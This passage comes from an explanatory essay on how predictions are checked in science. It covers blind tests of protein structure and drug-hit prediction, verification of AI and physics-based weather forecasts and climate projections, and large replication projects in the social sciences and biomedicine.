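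Predictions of how strongly a ligand binds were much worse. The best result was a Kendall's τ of 0.42, which means the prediction put two randomly chosen ligands in the right order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The organisers then gave the participants the measured structures and asked them to predict again. The predictions didn't improve, so even a perfect structure would not have been enough to predict binding strength well.

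Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that progress seemed "to have stalled". For single proteins, this is mostly because little room for improvement is left, but predictions of RNA and antibody structures could still improve a lot.

The next round, CASP17, ended its prediction season in September 2026, and its conference opened in Rome on 30 November. CASP planned to put the assessments on its website a day earlier, but the assessors' papers are still to come. The only results in the press so far come from one of the winners, the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, list first places for the centre's joint team with Nankai University in categories including single proteins, complexes and immune complexes, but give no scores. A team can come first on immune complexes and still get most of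 them wrong, so these rankings can't show whether the plateau is over.

### Confidence scores

Most people who use AlphaFold want the shape of a protein that nobody has measured, so they have to rely on the program's own estimate of its accuracy at each residue. CASP tests these estimates too. In *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, Fadini, Studer and Read (2025) judged a new version of the test. A team called MassiveFold generated about 8,000 models of each target with AlphaFold 2, and the participants had to pick the best ones without seeing the measured structure.

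AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores worked very well for choosing among models of a single protein. On targets where the models differed enough for the choice to matter, the model with the highest confidence typically scored only 0.02 below the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best independent methods chose models about 0.05 below the best. For the surfaces where two proteins meet, a simple method that looks for agreement among the models made choices about 0.1 below the best on a similar scale, and no participant did better.

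Systems that predict structures don't always produce good confidence scores. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked AI coding agents, which write and run their own programs, to predict structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it. But they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts, so a scientist with five answers from such an agent would have little idea which one to use.

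A raw confidence score also isn't a probability. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) convert AlphaFold's scores for complexes into the probability that a predicted structure reaches a given standard of quality. They fit a curve on which a higher score never gives a lower probability. If the result is well calibrated, about 80% of the structures given an 80% probability will meet the standard.

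The AlphaFold database has recently gained high-confidence predictions of almost two million protein complexes. Laboratories will probably never measure most of them. Even if 95% were right, about 100,000 would be wrong, and the 95% estimate would have to come from proteins that laboratories did measure. Those proteins aren't a random sample, because some are much easier to purify and crystallise than others.

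### Why CASP gives clear answers

Keeping the structures secret prevents people from tuning a program until it matches the answer. But a hidden structure may still closely resemble one in the training data, and then a program can do well by something close to copying. Miao (2026), in *RNA Puzzles*, a talk about a similar blind test for RNA, calls such leakage a real risk and separates targets with a known template from those without one.

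A shared score and outside judges keep competitors from choosing the measure that makes them look best. CASP also penalises groups for skipping targets, so a team can't report only its successes. A subtler form of selection is still possible because each team can submit five models. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading groups had a smaller lead when only the first model counted. A biologist with no measured structure has to choose one model, so the first model's score is the more realistic guide.

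The number of targets matters as well. A single impressive prediction could be luck, but dozens are unlikely to be. CASP has collected 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds, though weather forecasts are tested even more often. It can collect this many because the laboratories were measuring the structures for their own research anyway, and CASP only asks them to withhold the results for a few months.

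This also means that CASP depends on what laboratories happen to measure. As the programs improve, suitable targets are getting harder to find. For 2026 the organisers told laboratories that a structure probably isn't hard enough for CASP if AlphaFold 3 can model it well. Harder targets make the test more informative about the programs' weaknesses, but average scores from 2026 will understate how well the programs do on ordinary proteins and aren't directly comparable with earlier scores.

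### Errors in the measured structures

The measured structures also contain errors. In CASP16, an assessor compared the models with the original data and suggested improvements to three of the experimental structures. Yuan and colleagues found that models agreed less well with measured structures that had more physically implausible features, such as badly placed atoms. In one protein from a turkey virus, the measurement showed a flexible loop where many programs predicted a helix. The assessors suspect that the protein may take both shapes, though nobody has tested this.

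When the programs were poor, a mismatch between prediction and experiment nearly always meant that the prediction was wrong. Now it can also mean that the measurement is wrong, or that both are right under different conditions. This is Duhem's problem again, and it affects CASP most for the proteins where prediction works best.

### What an accurate structure leaves open

A model can have a GDT_TS of 95 and still leave out much of what a biologist wants to know, because many proteins change shape as they work. CASP16 had ten targets with more than one shape, and the assessors counted five partial successes. Only one of the five included an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape.

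Agreeing on a score is also harder when the molecule moves. One target, a short flexible link between two parts of a bacterial protein, takes many shapes. The organisers had two kinds of experimental data on it, and none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both. The submissions that best fitted one kind ranked low on the other. Because there was no single correct structure to compare against, the assessors had to consider which data to trust and how much.

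The score also doesn't measure function. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports what the laboratories that supplied the structures thought of the models. They judged the models of several complexes accurate enough for meaningful biological interpretation, but this was expert opinion rather than the result of a blind test. An accurate structure doesn't show whether blocking the protein would help a patient either, so drugs designed with such models still need clinical trials.

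### Blind tests of drug-like molecules

CACHE (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-Finding Experiments) is a blind test of whether programs can find small molecules that bind to a given protein. *CACHE Challenge #3* describes the procedure. The organisers choose a protein and select 25 teams, and each team has three months to pick 100 molecules from a commercial catalogue. CACHE then buys the molecules and tests whether they bind. Any team with a promising molecule can choose up to 50 similar ones for a second round, because several related molecules that all bind are more convincing than one.

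The first challenge concerned part of LRRK2, a protein in which mutations can cause Parkinson's disease. *CACHE Challenge #1* notes that nobody knew of any molecule that bound to this part. *Active Learning-Guided Hit Optimization for the Leucine-Rich Repeat Kinase 2 WDR Domain* comes from one of the winning teams, which had five confirmed hits from a list of at most 100 molecules in the first round.

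Another team did worse. *Cache* reports one hit in the first round and four more possible hits in the second. Two of these four had a dissociation constant, the concentration at which half of the protein is bound, below 150 micromolar. This is weak binding, since many drugs bind at concentrations thousands of times lower. A different kind of test partly confirmed only one of the hits, and the team calls the quality of its hits uncertain.

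The success rate is lower partly because the task is harder. A protein model that is half right can still score 50, but a molecule counts as a success only if it binds strongly enough for the test to detect. Binding also depends on small differences in energy, which programs predict badly even from the measured structure, as the CASP16 results on ligands show.

CACHE is also a more expensive and less complete check. Nobody had measured the answers beforehand, so the organisers may have to buy and test 2,500 molecules in the first round alone. They learn what share of each team's choices bind, which is the team's positive predictive value. But they don't test the rest of the catalogue, so they can't tell how many binders no team chose.

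Other organisers in chemistry avoid this by measuring everything first, as CASP's laboratories do. In a 2026 challenge run by OpenADMET, participants predicted how strongly each of 750 compounds blocks enzymes that break down drugs in the body, while the organisers withheld the measurements. Blocking these enzymes can make other medicines dangerous. The winning company, Inductive (2026), announced that it had beaten more than 270 participants. Its press release gives the ranking but not the size of the errors, so a chemist can't tell from it whether the best predictions were good enough to use.

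## Weather forecasts and climate projections

Every weather forecast is a blind prediction because the weather hasn't happened yet, so nobody has to keep the outcome secret, as CASP's organisers must do with protein structures until the predictions are in. The forecast can be checked within days. A climate projection for 2080 is also a blind prediction, but it can't be checked for more than fifty years, and there is only one planet to compare it with.

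Weather forecasts and climate projections rely on much the same physics. A conventional model divides the atmosphere into a grid and steps it forward in time with equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Small errors in the starting state grow, so forecasters can say little about the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. Climate scientists instead project averages over decades, which depend mainly on how much energy the planet absorbs and gives off. For example, nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July 2080, but Paris will almost certainly be warmer that July than that January. The averages also depend on future emissions, which nobody can know in advance, so climate scientists project how much the planet will warm if emissions follow a given path.

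### Scoring a weather forecast

Meteorologists call the systematic scoring of forecasts against what later happened "forecast verification". For a quantity such as temperature, the usual score is the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √{[(f₁ − o₁)² + … + (fₙ − oₙ)²] / n}

The f's are the forecasts and the o's are the observations. Suppose a forecaster predicts 20, 22, 25 and 30 °C for four days, and the thermometer shows 21, 22, 23 and 34 °C. The errors are 1, 0, 2 and 4 degrees, their squares add up to 21, and the RMSE is √(21/4), or 2.3 degrees. This is higher than the average error of 1.75 degrees because squaring gives extra weight to the 4-degree error.

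For probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain, meteorologists often use the Brier score:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. Anna gives an 80% chance of rain on five of the days, and it rains on four of them. On the other five she gives 20%, and it rains on one. Her Brier score is 0.16. Ben says 50% every day and gets 0.25. Carla says 100% on the days Anna says 80% and 0% on the rest, is wrong twice, and gets 0.20.

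Anna and Ben are both calibrated, since it rains as often as their probabilities imply, but Ben's forecasts don help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Carla's forecasts are as informative as Anna's but overconfident. The Brier score penalises both uninformative and overconfident forecasts, and it gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the chance of rain is p but announces q can expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

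A single year provides a huge number of these comparisons. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) scored temperature forecasts for 2022 at 351,848 points on land and ten lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). With one set of forecasts a day, that comes to more than a billion values per model. Neighbouring points share the same weather, so the number of independent tests is far smaller, but still large.

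### How AI weather models proved themselves

In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. GraphCast predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead using patterns in past weather rather than by solving the equations of physics, then repeats the step on its own output. In December 2024 DeepMind followed it with GenCast, which produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. Both were compared with forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the leading physics-based model. GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of the targets, according to a Czech news report, VTM's *Počasí v Evropě bude předpovídat AI*.

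Those tests used past weather, so they lacked CASP's protection against tuning a model to known answers. Live forecasting provides that protection. ECMWF started running its own AI system, AIFS, in February 2025 and added a 51-member ensemble version on 1 July. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS's medium-range errors were typically 5–15% smaller than the physics-based model's. For rain and snow the improvement was about 10%, so an AIFS forecast was as good as a physics-based one issued half a day to a day later. ECMWF runs both systems and has little reason to favour either.

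AIFS placed tropical cyclones more accurately but tended to underestimate their strength, and an ECMWF scorecard shows that its temperature forecasts were worse high in the atmosphere. The US National Hurricane Center also uses AI models. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model made three-day forecasts as good as earlier two-day ones. But Dan Brown, the centre's head of operations, warned that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next.

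These systems still depend on physics-based models. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that an official at the US weather agency credits much of the gain to training data that came mostly from older physics-based models. AIFS also starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather. When ECMWF upgraded that system in 2026, it retrained AIFS to match. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports mixed scores for January to March 2026. The retrained version did better than the old one when both started from the upgraded system's estimate and were scored against it, but it did worse in places when each version was scored against its own starting estimate.

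### Record-breaking weather

AI models learn from past weather, so there was good reason to doubt their forecasts of unprecedented weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined cases from 2020 in which the temperature or wind at some place went beyond anything in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, counting each place and time separately. For every kind of record, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, HRES, had smaller errors than GraphCast and two other AI models at nearly all lead times, though GraphCast had been better than HRES on temperature overall. The further a temperature rose above the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it.

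Part of this gap may come from how developers train the models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that tomorrow will reach 40 °C and a 90% chance that it will reach 30 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 31 °C, so a network trained to minimise squared error will predict 31. HRES computes one possible course of the weather and will sometimes predict 40. If we score only the days that reached 40 °C, the forecast of 31 is off by 9 °C, while a forecaster who predicts 40 every day gets a perfect score. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

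Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they also chose cases by what the models had forecast instead of what had happened, and HRES still performed best. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose second author led the earlier study, found that the ranking changed with the score. In 2022 HRES missed 47% of heat records and GraphCast missed 70%. But 65% of the heat records that HRES forecast did not happen, compared with 50% for GraphCast and 29% for Aurora, another AI model. On a score that includes false alarms, HRES came last at longer lead times. That score can count a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, which makes it a strange choice for anyone who issues heatwave warnings.

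Comparing ensembles is fairer, because both kinds of model then give probabilities. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with an operational version of GenCast and a newer DeepMind model, WeatherNext 2. Three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but improved the ensemble's Brier score by only 14%.

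The results also depended on which temperature data were treated as true. Two of ECMWF's gridded estimates contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, but share only 317,268. The AI models were clearly better when judged against one estimate and had no consistent advantage against the other. At 5,778 weather stations, their Brier scores for records were 7–19% better. The station data are the best available evidence for resolving this disagreement, so AI ensembles probably did forecast record heat better than ECMWF's 2022 ensemble. This result covers one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. The claim that physics-based models forecast records better appeared in April 2026, and other researchers had a detailed reply by October because the forecasts and weather data were already archived.

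### Indirect checks on climate models

Climate scientists can't yet compare projections for 2080 with observations, so they rely on indirect checks. One is to run a model over the past century and see whether it reproduces the observed warming. This test is weaker than it may seem because modellers already know how much the world warmed. Their models contain adjustable numbers for processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* that modellers don't always choose these numbers independently of the record they are trying to match.

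A model is less likely to match a more distant climate by accident. During the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the air held about a third less carbon dioxide than before industrialisation, and the planet was perhaps 5 to 7 °C colder. When Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2021) ran a leading American model, CESM2, under those conditions, it simulated cooling of more than 11 °C. This is good evidence that CESM2 responds too strongly to carbon dioxide, although temperatures inferred from ice and sediment are uncertain.

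Volcanic eruptions provide a faster test of climate models. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and spread a haze of sulphate droplets that reflected sunlight. James Hansen and colleagues at NASA forecast a cooling of about half a degree by late 1992, and the planet cooled by roughly that much. Soden and colleagues (2002) later found that a model matched the cooling only if its atmosphere lost water vapour as it cooled. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so the same process in reverse amplifies warming. But the haze cleared within a few years, too soon to test how the deep ocean takes up heat over decades.

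### Old projections compared with what happened

The most direct check on climate projections is to compare those made decades ago with the temperatures that followed. Hausfather and colleagues found 17 usable projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, and compared each with observed temperatures after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest. They left a projection from 2007 out of the main analysis because ten years was too short for the warming to stand out from natural variation.

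A projection can fail because the model is wrong or because emissions took a different path. As the economist McKitrick (2020) noted in a commentary on the study, the emission forecasts come from outside the climate model. Hausfather and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, based on radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre. If ΔT is the warming over a period and ΔF is the increase in forcing from human causes, then

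implied transient climate response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF,

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If forcing rose by 1.85 watts, half a doubling's worth, and the planet warmed by 0.9 °C, the implied response is 1.8 °C per doubling. They calculated this once from each projection and once from observations, and checked whether the two agreed within the uncertainty.

On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming. Four projected too much warming and three too little. After the adjustment for actual forcing, 14 were consistent. One projection from 1970 was consistent on temperature alone but not after the adjustment.

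The best-known case is the projection Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. His middle scenario overestimated warming by about 54%, and critics have often cited it as a failure. But its forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing, mostly because Hansen expected more methane and more of the industrial gases called halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of roughly 21% per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty, so the model was probably only somewhat too sensitive.

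Old climate projections can now be checked against up to half a century of observations, and they did fairly well. This is a reason not to dismiss newer projections just because nobody can verify them yet. Hausfather and colleagues gave each of 17 old projections a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that the temperature won't change. The average was 0.69, and the lowest was 0.19. Anyone who ignores the models still has to plan for some future climate, and planning for an unchanged one would have been worse than following any of the 17. This wasn't obvious in the 1970s, when many scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

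These projections are weaker evidence than 17 independent tests would be, however, because three come from Hansen's 1988 paper and all 17 concern the same rise in global temperature. They also cover only the global average, so a farmer can learn little from them about rainfall in her region.

Matching past temperatures does not by itself show that a model is sound. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, took the study as a sign that current models are "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". Several models from the 1970s, however, got the temperature right partly for the wrong reasons. They ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them too sensitive, and left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. These errors roughly cancelled, but such a model can go wrong without warning if the balance between carbon dioxide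 and other influences changes.

### Forty years of estimating climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, once the ocean has finished warming in response. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it for the US National Academy of Sciences, mainly from a few models by two research groups. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has revised the estimate several times since.

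| Assessment | Range (°C) | Best estimate (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 3 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5 | 3 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 | none given |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 | 3 |

It took 42 years to halve the range, and the final best estimate was the same as the first. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because Charney's panel gave no exact probability for its range, while the IPCC's recent ones are meant to have at least a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. In 2021 the IPCC also gave a wider range of 2 to 5 °C, with a 90% chance of containing the true value.

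More years of thermometer readings narrow the estimate of the transient response only slowly, partly because nobody knows exactly how much air pollution has cooled the planet. If the planet has warmed by 1 °C and forcing has risen by 3 watts per square metre, the formula above gives a transient response of 1.2 °C. If pollution cancelled more of the greenhouse effect and forcing rose by only 2 watts per square metre, the same warming gives 1.9 °C. Clouds are another large source of uncertainty, since they both reflect sunlight and trap heat.

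The range narrowed in 2021 mostly because the IPCC, following a synthesis by Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), combined evidence from past climates, the warming since the nineteenth century, and individual processes such as cloud formation. Three independent estimates with a standard error of 1 °C each have an average with a standard error of about 0.6 °C. As with the repeated food surveys, averaging reduces the error this much only if the estimates don't share an error. Ice cores and satellite measurements of clouds are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

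### AI models of the climate

An AI weather model that does well over ten days may drift or break down over decades. The most developed alternative is ACE2, a neural network from the Allen Institute for AI that simulates the atmosphere in six-hour steps for about a century. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that ACE2 reproduces the global temperature trend from 1940 to 2020.

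That result is less impressive than it sounds. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) explains that the user supplies the sea surface temperature at every step. The sea covers about 70% of the planet, so much of the warming is in the input. The version trained on ERA5 also has no input for aerosols, the particles in air pollution, so it can't show directly what would happen if countries cleaned up their air.

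Another version calculates the sea temperature itself, treating the ocean as a simple layer of water. Its developers trained it on simulations from a physics-based model called SHiELD, with carbon dioxide at today's level, doubled and quadrupled. It then successfully reproduced a simulation with tripled carbon dioxide that was not in its training data, although the training data did include levels above and below that one.

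A test on real temperatures has a similar limitation. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) examines ACE2's temperature errors for 1996 to 2010, which its developers left out of the training data. Those years are 25 to 30 years later than the average training year. But the training data included most of the years from 2011 to 2022, which were even warmer, so even a perfect score would not show that ACE2 is accurate in a climate hotter than any in its training data.

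A harder test would be to train the network only on SHiELD's simulations with today's and doubled carbon dioxide, then compare its predictions for quadrupled carbon dioxide with SHiELD's. If they matched, that would show the network can imitate SHiELD beyond its training data. Evidence that SHiELD is right about the Earth would still have to come from ice ages, volcanic eruptions and the slowly growing record of warming.

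## How often published findings replicate

Most claims in psychology or cancer research are never checked by repeating the study, because that takes months or years and few researchers want to spend that time on someone else's idea. In the last fifteen years or so, several large groups have tested published findings again with new data. Roughly half of the findings replicated, though the share depends on which findings the groups chose and what they counted as replication.

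### The SCORE programme

The US defence research agency DARPA funded the largest of these efforts, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE). Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that Adam Russell, who had the idea, wanted a kind of credit score for scientific claims, so that officials could tell a claim that can support a policy from one that "might make for a book in the airport". To test whether such a score works, the researchers first needed a large set of retested claims.

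Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report those tests in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They started with a random sample of 3,900 papers from 2009 to 2018, in fields such as economics, psychology and education. They narrowed it to 1,500 and looked for teams with the skills to repeat the studies. Teams began work on 198 papers and finished 164, which came from 54 journals and yielded 274 claims. All the claims were positive results, meaning that the original papers reported an effect.

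Each team registered its plan in advance, and the plan was checked by reviewers, including an original author if one agreed. Some teams collected new data, while others tested the claim on existing data that the original study hadn't used. The median replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original one.

Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) had statistically significant replication results in the original direction. Some papers contributed several claims, so Tyner and colleagues also counted each paper once, giving partial credit when only some of its claims replicated. The replication rate by that count was 49.3%, with a 95% interval from 43.8% to 54.7%.

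The median effect was also smaller in the replications, at 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Tyner and colleagues measured effects with Pearson's r, a correlation that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. In a comparison of two equally sized groups, these values correspond to differences of about 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. By the sample-size rule given earlier, detecting the smaller effect takes about six times as many people.

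Effect sizes were bound to shrink somewhat, because selecting positive results favours studies whose estimates were inflated by chance. But most of that selection happened before the project chose which results to replicate. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of all the relevant results were statistically significant.

Effect sizes shrank much more in replications that needed new data, where the median r fell from 0.28 to 0.11, than in those that used existing data, where it fell from 0.13 to 0.10. A likely reason is that existing data often come from large surveys, which can detect small effects without luck. The success rates were nevertheless almost the same, at 48% and 51% of papers.

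Education had the highest success rate of the six disciplines, at 63%, and economics had the lowest, at 42.5%. But only 13 of the papers were about education, and chance could easily produce differences of this size, so SCORE is not good evidence that education research is more reliable than economics research.

### Rates in other fields

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists led by Brian Nosek, published its attempt to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. Colin Camerer and colleagues published their attempt to repeat 18 laboratory experiments in economics in 2016, and did the same for 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018.

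Two projects covered laboratory biology. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 experiments on cells and animals from 23 high-impact papers. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026), in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, selected experiments that used any of three common methods, including a maze test for mice. It first released its results in 2025. SPORR's *Estimating Replicability of Lab Biology Research at a National Level* (2025) reports that 56 laboratories carried out 143 replications, and AcademicJobs' *Understanding the Scope of Reproducibility Issues in Brazilian Biomedical Labs* gives the range of success rates. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* has the newest figures, from a project on health behaviour.

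| Field and year | What the researchers repeated | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 97 significant results from three journals | 36% |
| Experimental economics, 2016 | 18 laboratory experiments | 61% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 experiments | 62% |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 97 positive effects with numerical results | 43% |
| Brazilian biomedicine, 2025 | Experiments using three common methods | 15% to 45%, depending on the criterion |
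| Social and behavioural sciences, 2026 | 274 claims from 164 papers | 55% of claims, 49% of papers |
| Health behaviour, 2026 | 41 claims | 46% |

For psychology, economics, cancer biology, SCORE and the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, the figure is the share of replications that were significant in the original direction. The table is not a ranking of fields. Errington and colleagues cite a count of 307 psychology replications, some run at many sites at once, with a success rate of 64%. That is nearly twice the 2015 figure for psychology, and the two differ mainly in which studies people chose to repeat.

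The projects chose papers in very different ways. Errington and colleagues took the most cited and most read cancer papers of 2010 to 2012, while the Brazilian group chose by country and method. SCORE started with a random sample, but its teams could repeat only the studies they had the time, money and expertise for. They had to skip expensive studies more often, and nobody knows whether those replicate better or worse than cheap ones.

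The replication rate also depends on the unit counted. If one paper makes ten claims that all replicate and another makes a single claim that doesn't, the rate is 91% by claim and 50% by paper. In cancer biology the unit was the effect, and one experiment could contain several, such as a drug's effects on tumour size and on survival.

The median replication effect in the cancer project was 85% smaller than the original, a far larger drop than in SCORE. Replication effects averaged about half the original size in the 2015 and 2018 projects and about two-thirds in the economics experiments.

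Errington and colleagues also repeated some experiments that had originally found no effect, and 80% of those null results replicated by most of the criteria they used. That rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because an experiment too small to detect an effect will also find none. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical research to a diagnostic test that identifies treatments worth trying in patients. They point out that the project doesn't establish how often preclinical research misses real effects. Projects that mostly repeat positive results can reveal false positives, but they can't measure how many effective drugs laboratories abandoned.

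### What counts as a successful replication

In the 2015 psychology project, 36% of replications produced significant results, and the replicating teams judged 39% successful. Zimmer gives the second figure as the success rate, but both are correct. Success rates can vary far more depending on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria to the SCORE replications, each wherever its assumptions allowed, and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

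Suppose researchers compare 64 people who eat a certain food with 64 who don't, and the eaters' blood pressure is 0.5 standard deviations lower, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.85. Another team repeats the study with 400 people in each group and finds a difference of 0.2, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.34.

The usual criterion is whether the replication is significant in the original direction. This replication succeeds by that criterion, because its estimate of 0.2 is positive, like the original's 0.5, and its interval excludes zero. A stricter criterion is whether the original estimate lies inside the replication's interval. The replication fails by this criterion, because 0.5 is well above the interval's upper limit of 0.34. A third approach is to pool the two studies, weighting each by its size. The pooled estimate is (64 × 0.5 + 400 × 0.2)/464, or 0.24, which is clearly significant,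 so the replication succeeds by this approach.

If the second team had found a difference of only 0.1, its interval would have run from −0.04 to 0.24. Its result would not have been significant, but the pooled estimate of 0.16 still would have been.

| Criterion | Replication finds 0.2 | Replication finds 0.1 | SCORE papers that passed | Cancer effects that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant in the original direction | Pass | Fail | 49.3% | 43% |
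| Original estimate inside the replication's interval | Fail | Fail | 28.6% | 18% |
| Pooled estimate significant | Pass | Pass | 74.8% | 62% |

When only positive results get published, pooling the original study with its replication makes findings seem to replicate more often than they do, because the original study's luck carries over into the test meant to check it. If the second team had used 64 people per group and found no difference, the pooled estimate would have been 0.25 and still barely statistically significant.

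The interval criterion has the opposite fault because it penalises precision. A replication with 10,000 people per group that found a difference of 0.4 would fail, although the food clearly works nearly as well as originally reported. A replication with ten people per group would pass even if it found no difference, because its interval would be wide enough to include almost any estimate.

Tyner and colleagues say that no criterion for successful replication is generally accepted. The verdicts of the people who ran the SCORE replications had a correlation of 0.98 with statistical significance, so they mostly relied on it. That is reasonable for deciding whether there is any effect, provided the sample is large. But a doctor choosing between a diet and a pill needs to know whether the effect is 0.2 or 0.5, and a verdict of "replicated" leaves out the size.

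### What replication costs

SCORE began in 2019 and published its main results in 2026. It involved 865 researchers, many of whom worked on predictions or reanalysed old data. The replication paper has 292 authors.

Experiments in cancer biology were harder to repeat. In 2013, Errington, Denis and colleagues set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers, and they completed 50 of the experiments (*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, 2021). The papers didn't describe any of the experiments in enough detail for the team to repeat them without asking the original authors. For about a third of the experiments, those authors didn't reply or gave no help. For 68%, the team couldn't get even summary data, so it estimated the original effects by measuring the bars in published graphs.

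The team also had trouble getting materials. For 136 experiments, it asked the original authors for cells, antibodies, animals or other items that nobody sold, and for 42 of those experiments the authors didn't offer to share them. In another case the authors agreed to send a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), but the legal agreement was still unfinished more than a year later, and the team remade the plasmid itself.

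Of the 193 experiments, 106 never reached an approved, published plan. The team didn't start another 11 and couldn't finish 26 more. Missing details and materials caused many of these losses, as did rising costs and cells that didn't behave as the original paper had described. One experiment required at least 80% of its brain cancer cells to carry an added gene. The team tried repeatedly, with new cells and advice from the original authors, but gave up without reaching 80%, so the original claim remains untested.

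The process took an average of 197 weeks, or nearly four years, from choosing a paper to the acceptance of the results. Laboratory work took 90 of those weeks, and writing the plan and getting it through review took 49.

The Brazilian project was also slow. In *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative*, Amaral, Neves and colleagues (2019) planned to repeat 60 to 100 experiments in three laboratories each and expected results in 2021, but the results arrived in 2025. eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research* reports that the main grant was one million reais, or about $275,000. That is less than $2,000 for each of the 143 replications, a low figure that presumably leaves out the salaries of people whom universities already employed.

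Skipping a replication can cost more than doing one. Errington and colleagues describe how the ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model of ALS. Earlier research had reported that the drugs slowed the disease in these mice, but the institute found that none did. Eight of them also failed in clinical trials, which cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of patients.

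Researchers still have little incentive to replicate published studies. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated a published AI study and couldn't match its results, and a journal rejected her paper because it lacked novelty. Zimmer reports that the US National Institutes of Health plans to fund replications of key ideas and to start a journal for them. Jeremy Berg, who used to run one of its institutes, called the plans "painfully naïve". He argued that the plans would need expensive, long-term commitments from the government, and that having more places to publish replications won't make universities value that work when hiring.

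### What a failed replication shows

A failed replication is ambiguous in the same way as any other failed prediction. The original claim may be false, the replication may have gone wrong, or the effect may depend on some condition that differed between the two studies.

In 2016 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues used this ambiguity to attack the 2015 psychology project, arguing that many of its replications differed too much from the originals. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Before the data came in, the project had asked the original authors whether they endorsed the new design. Endorsed replications succeeded about 60% of the time, and the others about 15%.

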